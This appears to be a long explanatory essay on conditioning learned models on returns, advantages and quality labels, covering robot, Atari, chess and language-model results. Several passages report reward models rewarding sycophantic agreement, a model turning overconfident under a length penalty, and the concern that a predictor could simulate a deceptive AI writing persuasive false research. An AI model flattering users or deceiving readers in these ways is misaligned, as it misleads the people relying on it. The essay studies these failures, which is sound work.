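| Method | Walking bodies, average of nine datasets | Medium-sized ant maze |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 75 | 0 |
| The same, requesting the best available return | 76 | 3 |
| The same, with learned action values added | 85 | 48 |
| QT, a leading method that also learns action values | 90 | 59 |

The new request helped RvS more. Its average score for the walking bodies rose from 58 with the best of three fixed requests to 67 with the new one. In the maze, where stitching matters most, the new request achieved almost nothing until Liu and colleagues added dynamic programming.

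### Labelling single actions on real robots

A return judges a whole run, so a good move in a failed run gets a bad label. The robot-arm model that Amin and colleagues describe, which developers condition on "Advantage: positive", avoids this by judging each action separately. The *advantage* of an action measures how much better things went than expected:

A = rewards over the next N steps + V(situation after N steps) − V(current situation)

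Here V is the second network's prediction of the return still to come. It learns this from how the recorded runs turned out.

This label allows some stitching. In the building example, suppose that half of the recorded visits to the junction ended well. Then V is 0.5 at the junction and 0 at door A. Looking one step ahead, turning right at A has an advantage of 0.5 and turning left has 0. At the junction, the correct exit has an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong one −0.5. A model that doesn't see its history and always takes actions with a positive advantage therefore completes the run that no source completed. V reflects the sources' average result rather than the best possible one, so in longer tasks the label may still undervalue a promising situation.

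On the real robots, most of the measured gain came from new data. According to Physical Intelligence, demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed about half the time, but not every time. Amin and colleagues got slightly better results when they marked all the human demonstrations for a particular task as positive than when they sorted them. Completed tasks per hour on the hardest jobs doubled later, when they added recordings of the robot's own attempts.

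The robots also improved without human corrections. In each of two rounds, they made 300 uncorrected attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the number of items completed per hour rose by 50% over both rounds. In a stricter test, the starting policy often left a shirt's collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 uncorrected attempts, the policy folded the shirt properly 97% of the time.

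Assembling boxes took more help than the shirt task. Each round included 600 unaided attempts and 360 in which an operator could step in. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round, then reached twice its starting level after the second. The contrast between the two tasks supports a recommendation in *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, that developers report the number of physical trials and the rate of human intervention alongside success rates.

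How Amin and colleagues used the new data also mattered. On the T-shirt task, they tried two other methods on the same recordings: one that imitated actions in proportion to their estimated advantage, and PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Both folded far fewer items per hour than the conditioned model and barely improved on the policy trained from demonstrations. The first had a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly. PPO was stable only when they restricted it to very small changes.

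## What if the label rewards luck or appearance?

In the last section, asking the model for a high score worked best when the same actions always earned the same score. But chance or a rater's taste often affects the score too. The model then copies whatever went with high scores in the data, including behaviour that earned them by luck or by making a good impression.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a simple example of luck. A player has a safe option that always pays 1 and two gambles that lose money on average. One gamble pays 1 half the time and loses 6 the other half, averaging −2.5. The other never pays exactly 1. The recorded players picked among the three options at random.

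Two thirds of the recordings with a payoff of 1 show the safe option, and one third show the gamble. A return-conditioned model asked for a payoff of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average payoff is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17. More data would not help, because the model has already learned the correct proportions.

When asked for a payoff of exactly 1, the model gets it about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for the recorded players. But by that standard, a loss of 6 is no worse than any other miss.

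*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a more extreme case. One action gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 1%, and another always gives 10. If a user asks for 100, the highest return in the data, the model takes the first action and gets about 1 on average.

### Conditioning on average results

Paster and colleagues prove that, with exact learning, a model can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if the outcome contains no information about the environment's luck. This means that once the history and actions are known, learning that a run met the request must not change the probabilities of what happened next. A payoff of 1 fails this test because it implies that any gamble in that run won.

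The remedy, ESPER, replaces each run's return with the average return of runs with similar behaviour. A network first sorts the recorded runs into clusters. Training rewards this network when the clusters help predict the player's actions, and penalises it when they help a second network predict how the environment responded. The penalty stops the network from separating lucky runs from unlucky ones. Without the reward, it could put every run into one cluster. Another network then estimates the average return in each cluster, and the developer trains an ordinary return-conditioned model with those averages as labels.

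In the gambling example, each option gets its own cluster. Every run that took the −2.5 gamble is now labeled −2.5, even if it won, so a model asked for 1 always takes the safe option.

Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER on two games involving chance. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half the recorded games came from a nearly perfect player and half from one who always stacked pieces on the right. In a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the player wins by making a 128 tile. The recorded games mixed random play with play by a trained program. The table shows each method's best average score, where 1 is the maximum.

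| Task | Return conditioning | CQL (learns action values) | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | at most 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper reports inconsistent scores for return conditioning in Connect Four. Its table gives 0.8, but the text says the score never exceeded 0.2, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24, so 0.8 is probably a mistake. Each score comes from only three training runs, but most of the gaps between scores are large. In 2048, return conditioning did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with 250,000.

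In the gambling task, ESPER clearly beats its only source, which chose at random. In Connect Four and 2048, it seems to match its best source but not beat it. A nearly perfect player supplied half the Connect Four games, and in 2048 the average returns that ESPER learned matched those of the programs that produced the data.

ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the environment responds, and its results vary with the clustering. When nothing is random, each run can have its own cluster, and the method becomes ordinary return conditioning.

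### Separating choices from chance

Yang and colleagues object that ESPER handles random changes of situation but not random rewards. They also point out that two different behaviours can have the same average return, so a model asked for that average may blend them.

Dichotomy of Control conditions the model on a learned code, z, instead of a return. A network summarises the rest of each recorded run in z, and the model learns to predict actions given z. Training constrains z to have no mutual information with the next reward or the next situation, given the history and the action, so z can describe what the player will do but not how lucky the player will be. When the model acts, software samples many codes, estimates the average return for each, and gives the model the code with the highest estimate.

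Yang and colleagues prove that a policy conditioned on any code in the data achieves exactly its estimated return, as long as the constraint holds, the networks have learned perfectly and the recordings reflect the real environment. Their simplest test has two options. The better one wins with probability 1 − p, but the sources choose it only with probability p. The worse one wins with probability p, and the sources choose it with probability 1 − p. When p = 0.1, wins with the better option and wins with the worse one each make up 9% of all choices. A return-conditioned model therefore picks each option half the time and wins 50% of the time. Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible 90%.

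The method also did well on a grid where the player often slides sideways. When most of the recorded play was good, it performed about the same as return conditioning. When 70% of the recorded actions were random, return conditioning was hardly better than plain cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still learned a reasonable policy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not solve stitching.

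### Regression to the mean

Both methods rely on luck averaging out over similar runs. Many labels have errors from other causes, such as a hurried rater or a poorly designed test. Let V be the true quality of an answer, X the error and U = V + X the label, with quality and error both averaging zero. If both are normally distributed, the expected quality of an answer with label u is

E[V | U = u] = u × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

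where a is the variance of quality, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is positive if better answers tend to be overrated. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the same factor for answers whose labels exceed a high threshold.

If quality and error are independent and both have variance 1, the factor is one half, so a label of 3 gives an expected quality of 1.5. Only 1.7% of answers have labels that high, but about 7% have a quality of at least 1.5. The label is high partly because the answer is good and partly because the error happened to be positive. A perfect predictor asked for a label of 3 produces answers with the same mix of quality and error, so only 1.7% of them have a true quality of 3 or more.

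In this case, asking for a higher label still gives higher quality, but less than the label suggests. Errors that are negatively correlated with quality can reverse the effect. Suppose raters tend to mark good answers down and bad ones up, so that the error has a variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5 with quality. A label of 3 then gives an expected quality of −0.75, which is worse than the average answer.

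### When a few labels are badly wrong

Normally distributed errors are almost never very large. Suppose instead that 99% of labels have the same error distribution as before, with a standard deviation of 1, while the other 1% have errors with a standard deviation of 10.

| Label requested | Expected quality, all errors ordinary | Expected quality, 1% of errors much larger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
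| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

About one label in 360 is above 6, which is plenty of examples, but nearly all of them are mislabelled answers of ordinary quality. A user who asks for a 6 therefore gets worse answers than one who asks for a 4. Carlson had to remove computer programs and flagged accounts from the highest-rated Lichess data for a similar reason.

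Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out what happens as the requested label rises without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their result concerns *heavy-tailed* errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. With such errors,

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

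so selecting for extreme labels does no better in the end than not selecting at all. An earlier blog post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, explains why. With normal distributions, a very high total usually combines a fairly high quality with a fairly high error, because an extreme value of either is so improbable. With heavy tails, a very high total usually comes from one extreme value, and if errors have the heavier tail, that value is nearly always an error.

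The proof assumes that quality and error are independent, that quality has a finite average, and that error has a much heavier tail than quality. It also uses a slightly stricter definition of a heavy tail than the one above. The opposite result holds for independent errors with sufficiently light tails. In that case, expected quality rises without limit as the requested label rises, provided quality has no upper limit.

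The independence assumption is the weak point, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. In their example, errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Answers of middling quality, between −1 and 1, get noisy labels, and the rest get perfectly accurate ones. A very high label then almost always belongs to a middling answer with a lucky error, because excellent answers are much rarer. Kwa and colleagues state that expected quality falls to 0 as the label rises without limit. By direct calculation it approaches 1, the top of the middling range, but their conclusion still holds because quality no longer rises without limit.

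When label errors depend on answer quality, asking for a high label can also produce answers that are worse than average. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the errors have heavy tails, and the worst answers tend to get the largest positive errors. As the requested label rises, expected quality approaches its minimum.

Only measurement can show whether real labels have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two *reward models*, programs trained to score answers as human raters would. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that their errors were too. But Kwa and colleagues note that selecting strongly for high reward-model scores is known to lower true quality, and they think this is probably because the errors depend on quality.

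A critic commenting on the blog post gives an example of such dependence. A clever judge can usually tell whether a proposal is good, but if it contains expert manipulation, the judge's opinion may be unrelated to the proposal's merits. This failure does not behave like random noise.

### Earning a label for good conduct by appearance

Labels for honesty and ability can be wrong in this way. People rate pleasing answers highly, and they can mistake a confident tone or a long answer for knowledge. Reputation combines many people's judgements, so their separate mistakes average out, but someone who fools most of them in the same way keeps a good reputation. A reward model trained on human preferences can learn any bias they contain.

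ESPER would not correct these errors, because it would replace each answer's approval with the average for similar answers. If people like being agreed with, flattering answers have high approval on average, so the bias would remain.

Conditioning on user approval can make a model less honest than its average source. Suppose users state a false belief, and the sources correct it 60% of the time and agree with it 40% of the time. Users approve of 50% of the corrections and 70% of the agreeing answers. Approved corrections are then 30% of all answers, and approved agreeing answers are 28%. The formula for conditioning on success gives a correction rate of 30/58, or about 52%, for a model conditioned on approval. Its answers are more popular than the sources' answers, but it corrects the user less often.

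Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how often reward models give higher scores to this sort of agreement. They added a user's mistaken view to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

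They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. On prompts where agreeing with the falsehood scored higher, choosing from more answers made the chosen answer agree with it more often. On the rest, which were the majority, it made the chosen answer more truthful. However, a user who asks for a high score cannot easily tell which kind of prompt they have written.

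When selection is weak, the change in how often the model agrees is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of corrections)

where p is how often the model agreed before. A model that almost never accepts the falsehood has a p near zero, so a biased score changes its behaviour very little. The risk is greatest where the model is undecided.

The bias seems to start with human raters. Shapira and colleagues cite evidence that raters prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. They suggest that the effect may be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief it expresses, but they have not tested this. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because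 the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

Automated judges can exaggerate human tastes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness while trying to keep everything else the same. Three people compared each pair, as did four reward models and three commercial language models. The language models preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. Across all five traits, the automated judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

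These rewrites changed an answer's manner but not its truth, so the results show that a high score can reflect something other than quality, but not that the judges would reward a flattering lie. The human choices in the reward models' training data were only mildly skewed. When only one of the two answers used jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used list formatting, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

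### Can better signals fix the problem?

Russo attributes the failures of return conditioning to a mismatch between the label and the goal. He proves that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate, but only for success as the label defines it. That definition may be a return above some threshold, not what the user wants.

For tasks with graded returns, he proposes a label that removes the mismatch. The developer rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then marks each run as a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. A run with a rescaled return of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being marked a success. Any policy's success rate then equals its average rescaled return, so raising one raises the other.

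In this framework, using some other label multiplies the immediate gain from conditioning in a given situation by

√(Ĩ / I) × correlation

where I is the action-influence under the faithful label and Ĩ is the action-influence under the substitute. The correlation is between the values of the available actions under the two labels. A substitute that distinguishes more sharply between actions can beat the faithful label, as long as the correlation stays high. If the correlation is negative, as in the approval example, conditioning makes the model worse.

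Russo illustrates both effects with 100 options that the sources choose equally often. One reliably scores around 0.9. The other 99 are volatile, averaging 0.5 but often scoring close to 0 or 1. Faithful labels raise the probability of choosing the reliable option from 1% to 1.8%. Defining success as a score above 0.8 raises it to about 3%, because the reliable option passes that threshold 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%. With a threshold of 0.99, the model chooses the reliable option less often than the sources did, because that option passes only 1.5% of the time, compared with about 6% for a typical volatile one.

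Russo's reply is right about what makes conditioning harmful, but a faithful label does not make conditioning optimal. Suppose the sources choose equally often between the safe option, which always pays 1, and the gamble that wins 1 or loses 6. Rescaling labels a payoff of 1 as certain success and a loss of 6 as certain failure, so conditioning on success is the same as requesting a payoff of 1. The model still gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. That is better than the sources' −0.75, as the theorem guarantees, but much worse than the 1 earned by always playing safe. The shortfall remains because conditioning shifts the sources' choices only partway toward the safe option, and repeated rounds or a stronger weighting can reduce it.

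How easily a developer can get a faithful label depends on the task. The result of a chess game is indisputable, and a rating averages luck over many games. Tests can check code, and a program can check a formal proof. Shapira and colleagues argue that if a score based on this kind of check favours wrong answers, the check must be badly specified. In writing, each new word is simply added to the text, so the environment adds no luck between words, but a guess that happens to be right still gets a good label.

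Where no such check exists, more raters can help. The average of four independent ratings has a quarter of the error variance of a single rating, so in the earlier example with variances of 1, a label of 3 would give an expected quality of 2.4 instead of 1.5. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the raters share, such as a preference for flattery. Having someone other than the user rate the answers might remove some of that shared bias, if Shapira and colleagues' suggestion is correct.

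Developers can also try to remove a known bias from the scores. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra examples in which the padded or flattering answer was marked as worse. This reduced the rate of conflict with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of the conflict remained.

Removing one bias may also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to earn high reward-model scores, with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty was responsible.

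A developer who checked the corrected scores only on a fixed set of old answers could have missed this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The developer has to examine what the model writes after being optimised for the new score, and measure several traits at once. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct such biases, and none reported the necessary evidence.

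Honesty is harder to label than accuracy. Tests and proof checkers show whether a statement is true, but not whether the speaker believed it. Labelling by truth alone therefore penalizes sincere mistakes and can reward a speaker who guesses and claims to be certain. For advice and political judgement, there may be no agreed answer to check against, and approval is often the only label available at scale.

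## What happens when the request goes beyond anything in the data?

The labels in the last section could be misleading, but they were attached to real examples in the data. A user can also ask for a score that no recorded run reached, or for an essay better than any person has written. The data contain no examples of these, so the result depends on how the model generalises.

### Why the data give no answer

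Conditioning on a return R in situation s means calculating

P(a | s, R) = P(a and R | s) / P(R | s)

If no recorded run earned R from that situation, the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero, so the fraction is undefined. The prediction loss doesn't determine an answer either, because it measures the model only on the recorded data.

A network still produces an output. Suppose that in recordings of a racing game, runs that scored 20, 40 and 60 used 20%, 40% and 60% throttle. One network learns to match the throttle to the requested score, so it uses 90% throttle when a user asks for a score of 90. Another learns the same rule but uses 60% throttle for any request above 60. Both fit the data equally well. If the car leaves the track at anything above 70% throttle, the first network crashes and the second matches the best recorded score. If the track is straight, the first network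 beats that score.

A developer could not tell from the training scores which network they have. Maia-3's rating scale, which runs to 5000, has the same problem. Strong guidance carries a similar risk when it exaggerates the effect of a label.

### Asking a simulated walker for an expert's score

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) tested out-of-range requests on the D4RL walking tasks. It compared Decision Transformer, which receives history, with RvS, which does not.

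One set of recordings of a walker covered a policy's whole training, so most of the runs were poor. With these data, RvS did better as the requested return rose towards the best recorded return, then much worse once the request passed it. With better recordings of the same walker, RvS handled high requests, and Decision Transformer handled them with all three sets.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that Decision Transformer was ignoring requests it had never seen. It receives the request and the situation as separate items, so it can give the request little weight. To test this, they joined the two into a single item, which made the request hard to ignore. The altered model followed the request closely, and its performance fell quickly when the request was out of range. Decision Transformer's stability therefore seems to come from ignoring the request, not from an ability to satisfy it.

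No single requested return worked best for RvS on every set of recordings. Nguyen and colleagues tried 0.8 and 1.0 times the best recorded return, and one and two times an expert's return. The best choice was 0.8 times the best recorded return for one set of walker recordings and 1.0 times for the other two. As with top-percentage cloning, a developer has to find the right value by trying several in the task itself.

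### Teaching the model to level off

Nguyen and colleagues made two changes to the training. The first was to show the model good runs more often. They sorted the runs into 20 bands by return and drew from each band with probability proportional to

f / (f + λ) × exp(−d / κ)

where f is the share of runs in the band, d is how far the band's average return falls below the best recorded return, and λ and κ are constants. The second factor favours high returns. The first stops a band with only a few runs from dominating the training. Reweighting improved RvS at high requests, but its performance still dropped once the request passed the best return in the data.

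For the second change, Nguyen and colleagues took runs in the top 5% and added a random amount to the return label, enough to take it to or past the best return in the data. They then penalised the model if its action differed from the recorded one. This taught the model to respond to an impossibly high request by acting as the best recorded runs did.

The table shows average scores when the user always asked for an expert's return. An expert scores 100 and random actions score 0.

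| Recordings | RvS | RvS with both changes | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, half-trained policy | 73.3 | 73.6 | 71.5 |
| Walker, whole training | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 |
| Cheetah, half-trained policy | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| Cheetah, whole training | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 |

On data from the cheetah's whole training, RvS did no better than random when asked for expert performance. The two changes restored nearly all of the lost performance, but the value-based method CQL still had a higher average score, 80.6.

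When Nguyen and colleagues applied the second change to all the runs instead of the top 5%, the model did badly on the walker's whole-training data, because it had learned to respond to requests for very high returns with mediocre performance. Ideally, a model would achieve whatever return the user requests, but they describe this as hard or even impossible with poor data.

### Keeping Atari requests within range

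Lee and colleagues' Atari model sets its own target return by shifting its predicted returns upwards, using the same scale from −20 to 100 for every game. Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, found that the model could set targets between 60 and 100 in games whose recordings contained no returns in that range.

Their replacement uses each game's own records. For every return, it calculates what share of the recorded games with that return came from the last tenth of the source program's training, when the program was presumably at its best. A return that never occurred gets no weight.

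They also corrected the model's predictions of its own return, which could differ greatly from the recorded frequencies. The corrected prediction is a weighted average of the two, with a weight of 1/α on the model's prediction and the rest on the recorded frequencies. Here α is 1 plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two distributions differ. If the divergence is 1, each gets half the weight.

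Neither change required retraining. Across 39 games, the average of the middle half of scores rose from 1.35 to 1.73 times a human player's score, a 28% improvement. Tatematsu and Wachi counted 14 games that improved by more than 10% and four that declined by more than 10%. Used alone, the game-specific targets raised the average to 1.61, and the corrected predictions raised it only to 1.37.

The model usually scored higher when its target return was lower, but in Frostbite its score fell from 0.50 to 0.19 of the human level. The new method also changes which recorded returns the model gives more weight, so avoiding impossible targets may not account for the whole gain. The results come from a single trained model with 50 trials per game.

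### A high request that seemed to work

Nguyen and colleagues report two cases in which a model scored much higher than every run in its training data. They trained RvS on recordings of poor play in the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest, then asked it for five times the best recorded return. Plain RvS played about as badly as a random player. With both changes, it scored 19.1 in Qbert and 1.4 in Seaquest, on a scale where a professional player scores 100.

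That would meet the highest of the three standards, but the request may have contributed little to the result. Training had taught the model to treat any very high request as a request for the best recorded play. Playing that way throughout a long game could be enough to set a record, as may have happened with Lee and colleagues' model.

Nguyen and colleagues may also have overstated the gain by comparing uncapped test scores with capped totals from the DQN recordings. According to Tatematsu and Wachi, these recordings, which both studies used, cap each reward at one point.

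### Who would write something this good?

Language models give nonzero probability to almost any text, so conditioning on an extraordinary document almost always has a defined result. That result depends on which explanation for the document is most probable under the model, even if every explanation is unlikely.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of asking a very capable predictor for a full solution to the AI alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems do what people intend. A user can't condition the model on a solution being correct, only on text that somebody could have observed, such as a title or an endorsement. The model has to infer what kind of world would produce that text.

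When a prompt calls for work better than anything in the training data, a brilliant researcher may not be the most likely source of the text. A textbook with a grand title and glowing endorsements might be an April Fools' joke, and a page dated 2050 might be fiction written today. If the text is strange enough, the model may infer that somebody wrote it as a prompt for a language model, and continue it with more of the prompt.

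Another AI system could also have written the requested text. Hubinger and colleagues compare asking for an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 and in 2022. In 1990 the likely players were great human masters, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. Many of the highest-rated accounts in Carlson's Lichess data, for example, are computer programs.

The inference can change quickly. Suppose AI systems write one document in a thousand, and their documents are more likely than others to be very good.

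| Quality of the document | Share of human documents | Share of AI documents | Chance that an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | 0.2% |
| Outstanding | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| Almost beyond human ability | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

Hubinger and colleagues worry about this because the AI that the model predicts might be deceptive and write a convincing but false solution to manipulate its readers. This could happen even if the training data contains no such AI, as long as the model assigns some probability to one existing. The model could do harm without being superhuman. They point out that nobody should trust even a human researcher who was doing their best to act like a malign superintelligence.

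### Can a better prompt rule out the wrong author?

One remedy is to supply more evidence about the source. Developers could attach the real date and web address to every training document, so that users could later ask for a page from a particular journal. Users could also describe a world in which powerful AI is unlikely, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips.

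Hubinger and colleagues argue that this approach is limited by how likely the requested text is. Let p be the probability that the text appears in the ordinary way, and q the probability that a deceptive superintelligence already exists. If such an AI could fake any observation and knew what users would ask for, the odds that it wrote the text would be about q to p. If p is one in a million and q is one in ten thousand, those odds are 100 to 1. Adding unlikely details to the prompt lowers p and so raises the odds.

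This calculation assumes that the AI would choose to fake this particular text. If the chance of that were only one in a thousand, the odds would be 10 to 1 against deception. Hubinger and colleagues also mention a more benign possibility, in which the model infers a world where research is further along.

A more basic objection is that a real network may not make these inferences at all. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a language model might instead be a loose collection of rules of thumb, and are unsure how well their account fits models further trained on human feedback. The robot experiments justify this doubt. RvS and Decision Transformer learned from the same recordings but responded to high requests in opposite ways because their networks handled the input differently. A language model might likewise respond to an extreme prompt by writing like its best human sources.

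Hubinger and colleagues made some informal checks with versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model:

- Given only a title promising a full solution to alignment, it wrote that there was no single solution. When they added the name of a research group to the title, it claimed to present a solution, but mostly described what the report would contain.
- At the end of an article it had written about the future of AI, it said that an AI writer was the author. When they put the question of authorship at the start, it answered "Sophia".
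- It often judged news articles to be fake when they carried a date after 2022, even if it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. But it rejected one article dated 2050 and accepted it again when the date was 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July.

The first two results fit the theory, but the model may have learned to call itself an AI from further training. The third suggests that its judgements about sources were erratic. Karvonen's chess experiment is better evidence that a model can infer the wrong kind of source, since random opening moves led the model to predict weak play. However, the experiment tested whether a model would infer a weaker player, not whether it would infer a superhuman author.

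Hubinger and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to limit how ambitious the prompt is. A developer can write increasingly ambitious prompts, measure the quality of the answers, and stop when it no longer improves. Beyond that point, a more ambitious prompt makes a strange explanation more likely without improving the answers. The robot and Atari results support the same advice for the simpler reason that the model has no relevant examples beyond that point.

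### Learning what makes one attempt better than another

Other methods pass their sources more reliably because they get information that the recorded actions don't contain. T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced, starts from a small set of poor attempts that someone has ranked from worst to best. Instead of copying the actions, it learns a reward r̂(s) for each situation, chosen so that better attempts earn more in total. For attempts i and j, the model's probability that j is better is

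P(j better than i) = exp(Σⱼ r̂) / (exp(Σᵢ r̂) + exp(Σⱼ r̂))

where each sum runs over the situations in that attempt. Training adjusts r̂ until these probabilities agree with the ranking. A reinforcement-learning program then plays the game afresh and learns to earn as much of this reward as it can.

In the main test, a partly trained program supplied 12 attempts at each of eight Atari games. Brown and colleagues hid the on-screen score from T-REX, trained its reward function on short clips, and then let the learner play for 50 million frames. For comparison, they trained an imitation method on the same attempts.

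| Game | Best recorded attempt | Imitation | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

T-REX's average score beat the best recorded attempt in seven of the eight games and more than doubled it in four. Each T-REX score is the average of 30 games from the best of three training runs, which somewhat overstates the method's typical performance. The recorded attempts were also deliberately weak, so there was plenty of room to improve. When trained on attempts by novice human players, T-REX clearly beat the best one in three of five games.

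The rankings did not have to be fully accurate. When paid workers watched pairs of attempts and chose the better one, their combined judgements were right only 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In simulated walking tasks, Brown and colleagues also ranked attempts by when a learning program had made them, and got results comparable to those from true rankings on most datasets.

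T-REX still has to generalise beyond the data, but it extrapolates the reward rather than the action. If that reward is roughly right, the learner can find actions that no source took by playing the game itself. In Q*bert, it found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which never happened in the recordings.

The extrapolated reward can also be wrong. In Pong, it gave more credit for long games than for winning. In Hero, it was so poor that the learner scored nothing, although one recorded attempt had scored more than 13,000. Even the Q*bert success was partly luck, because the learned reward predicted high scores badly in that game.

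### Search and proofs that a program can check

Rules that apply equally to familiar and unfamiliar situations are a more reliable source of information. The rules of chess determine the position after any legal move, which allowed search to raise Allie to the level of 2500-rated players.

Proof checkers do the same for mathematics. A program such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, whether or not anyone has written a similar proof. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a model writes many attempts, the checker marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

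Practice can take a predictor far beyond its data even if every step is ordinary. Suppose a new proof needs 20 steps and a predictor gives each correct step a probability of one in ten. It would find the proof once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. If practice on easier problems raises the probability of each step to one in two, it would find the proof about once in a million attempts. Telling the original predictor that the proof is correct doesn't give it this practice.

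In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that a problem about meeting many constraints at once can be extremely hard even to approximate poorly (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced*, 2026). Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the proof has a Lean certificate and was one of 372 results OpenAI released that day.

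The proof clearly meets the highest standard, because nobody had proved the conjecture before. It also does more than rearrange known methods. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, says on Aaronson's blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, that it introduces a completely new code (a way of representing information with built-in redundancy) and uses a strange recursive construction.

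The certificate establishes that the proof is correct. But this proof, like the other recent AI proofs, can't show how much of the system's ability came from prediction and how much from reinforcement. AlphaProof is a clearer example of reinforcement because it trained mostly on its own proofs.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they might want from a powerful AI. For essays or political advice, a developer would have to learn the reward from human judgements, as T-REX does from rankings. A system that optimises such a reward beyond the range of those judgements can fail as T-REX did in Hero.

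## Do quality labels in training make language models better behaved?

The riskiest requests in the last section were for something unlike any training example. Developers can avoid that problem by attaching a label to real examples during training and asking for the same label later. For a language model, the label can be a quality score or just the address of the website that published the text.

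Quality labels have worked well for avoiding faults and less reliably for raising competence. They cut offensive text in one small model by a factor of about 13. Their effect on models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning has ranged from no gain to a gain of several points. None of these experiments shows a model doing better than the best of its training data.

### Marking each sentence good or bad

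Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested a method called *conditional training*:

1. Divide every training document into segments, which are sentences in ordinary text and lines in computer code.
2. Have a program score each segment.
3. Put a control token meaning "good" before each segment that reaches a threshold, and one meaning "bad" before each segment that doesn't.
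4. Train the model on everything, using the ordinary prediction loss.

When the model writes, the software puts the "good" token at the start and sets the probability of the "bad" token to zero. Korbak and colleagues left about 1% of segments without either token, which slightly improved the model's general ability.

Labelling whole documents worked much worse than labelling segments. With one label per document, a single insult in a long article would either give the whole article a bad label or be labelled good along with the rest. The robot developers in an earlier section labelled single actions for a similar reason.

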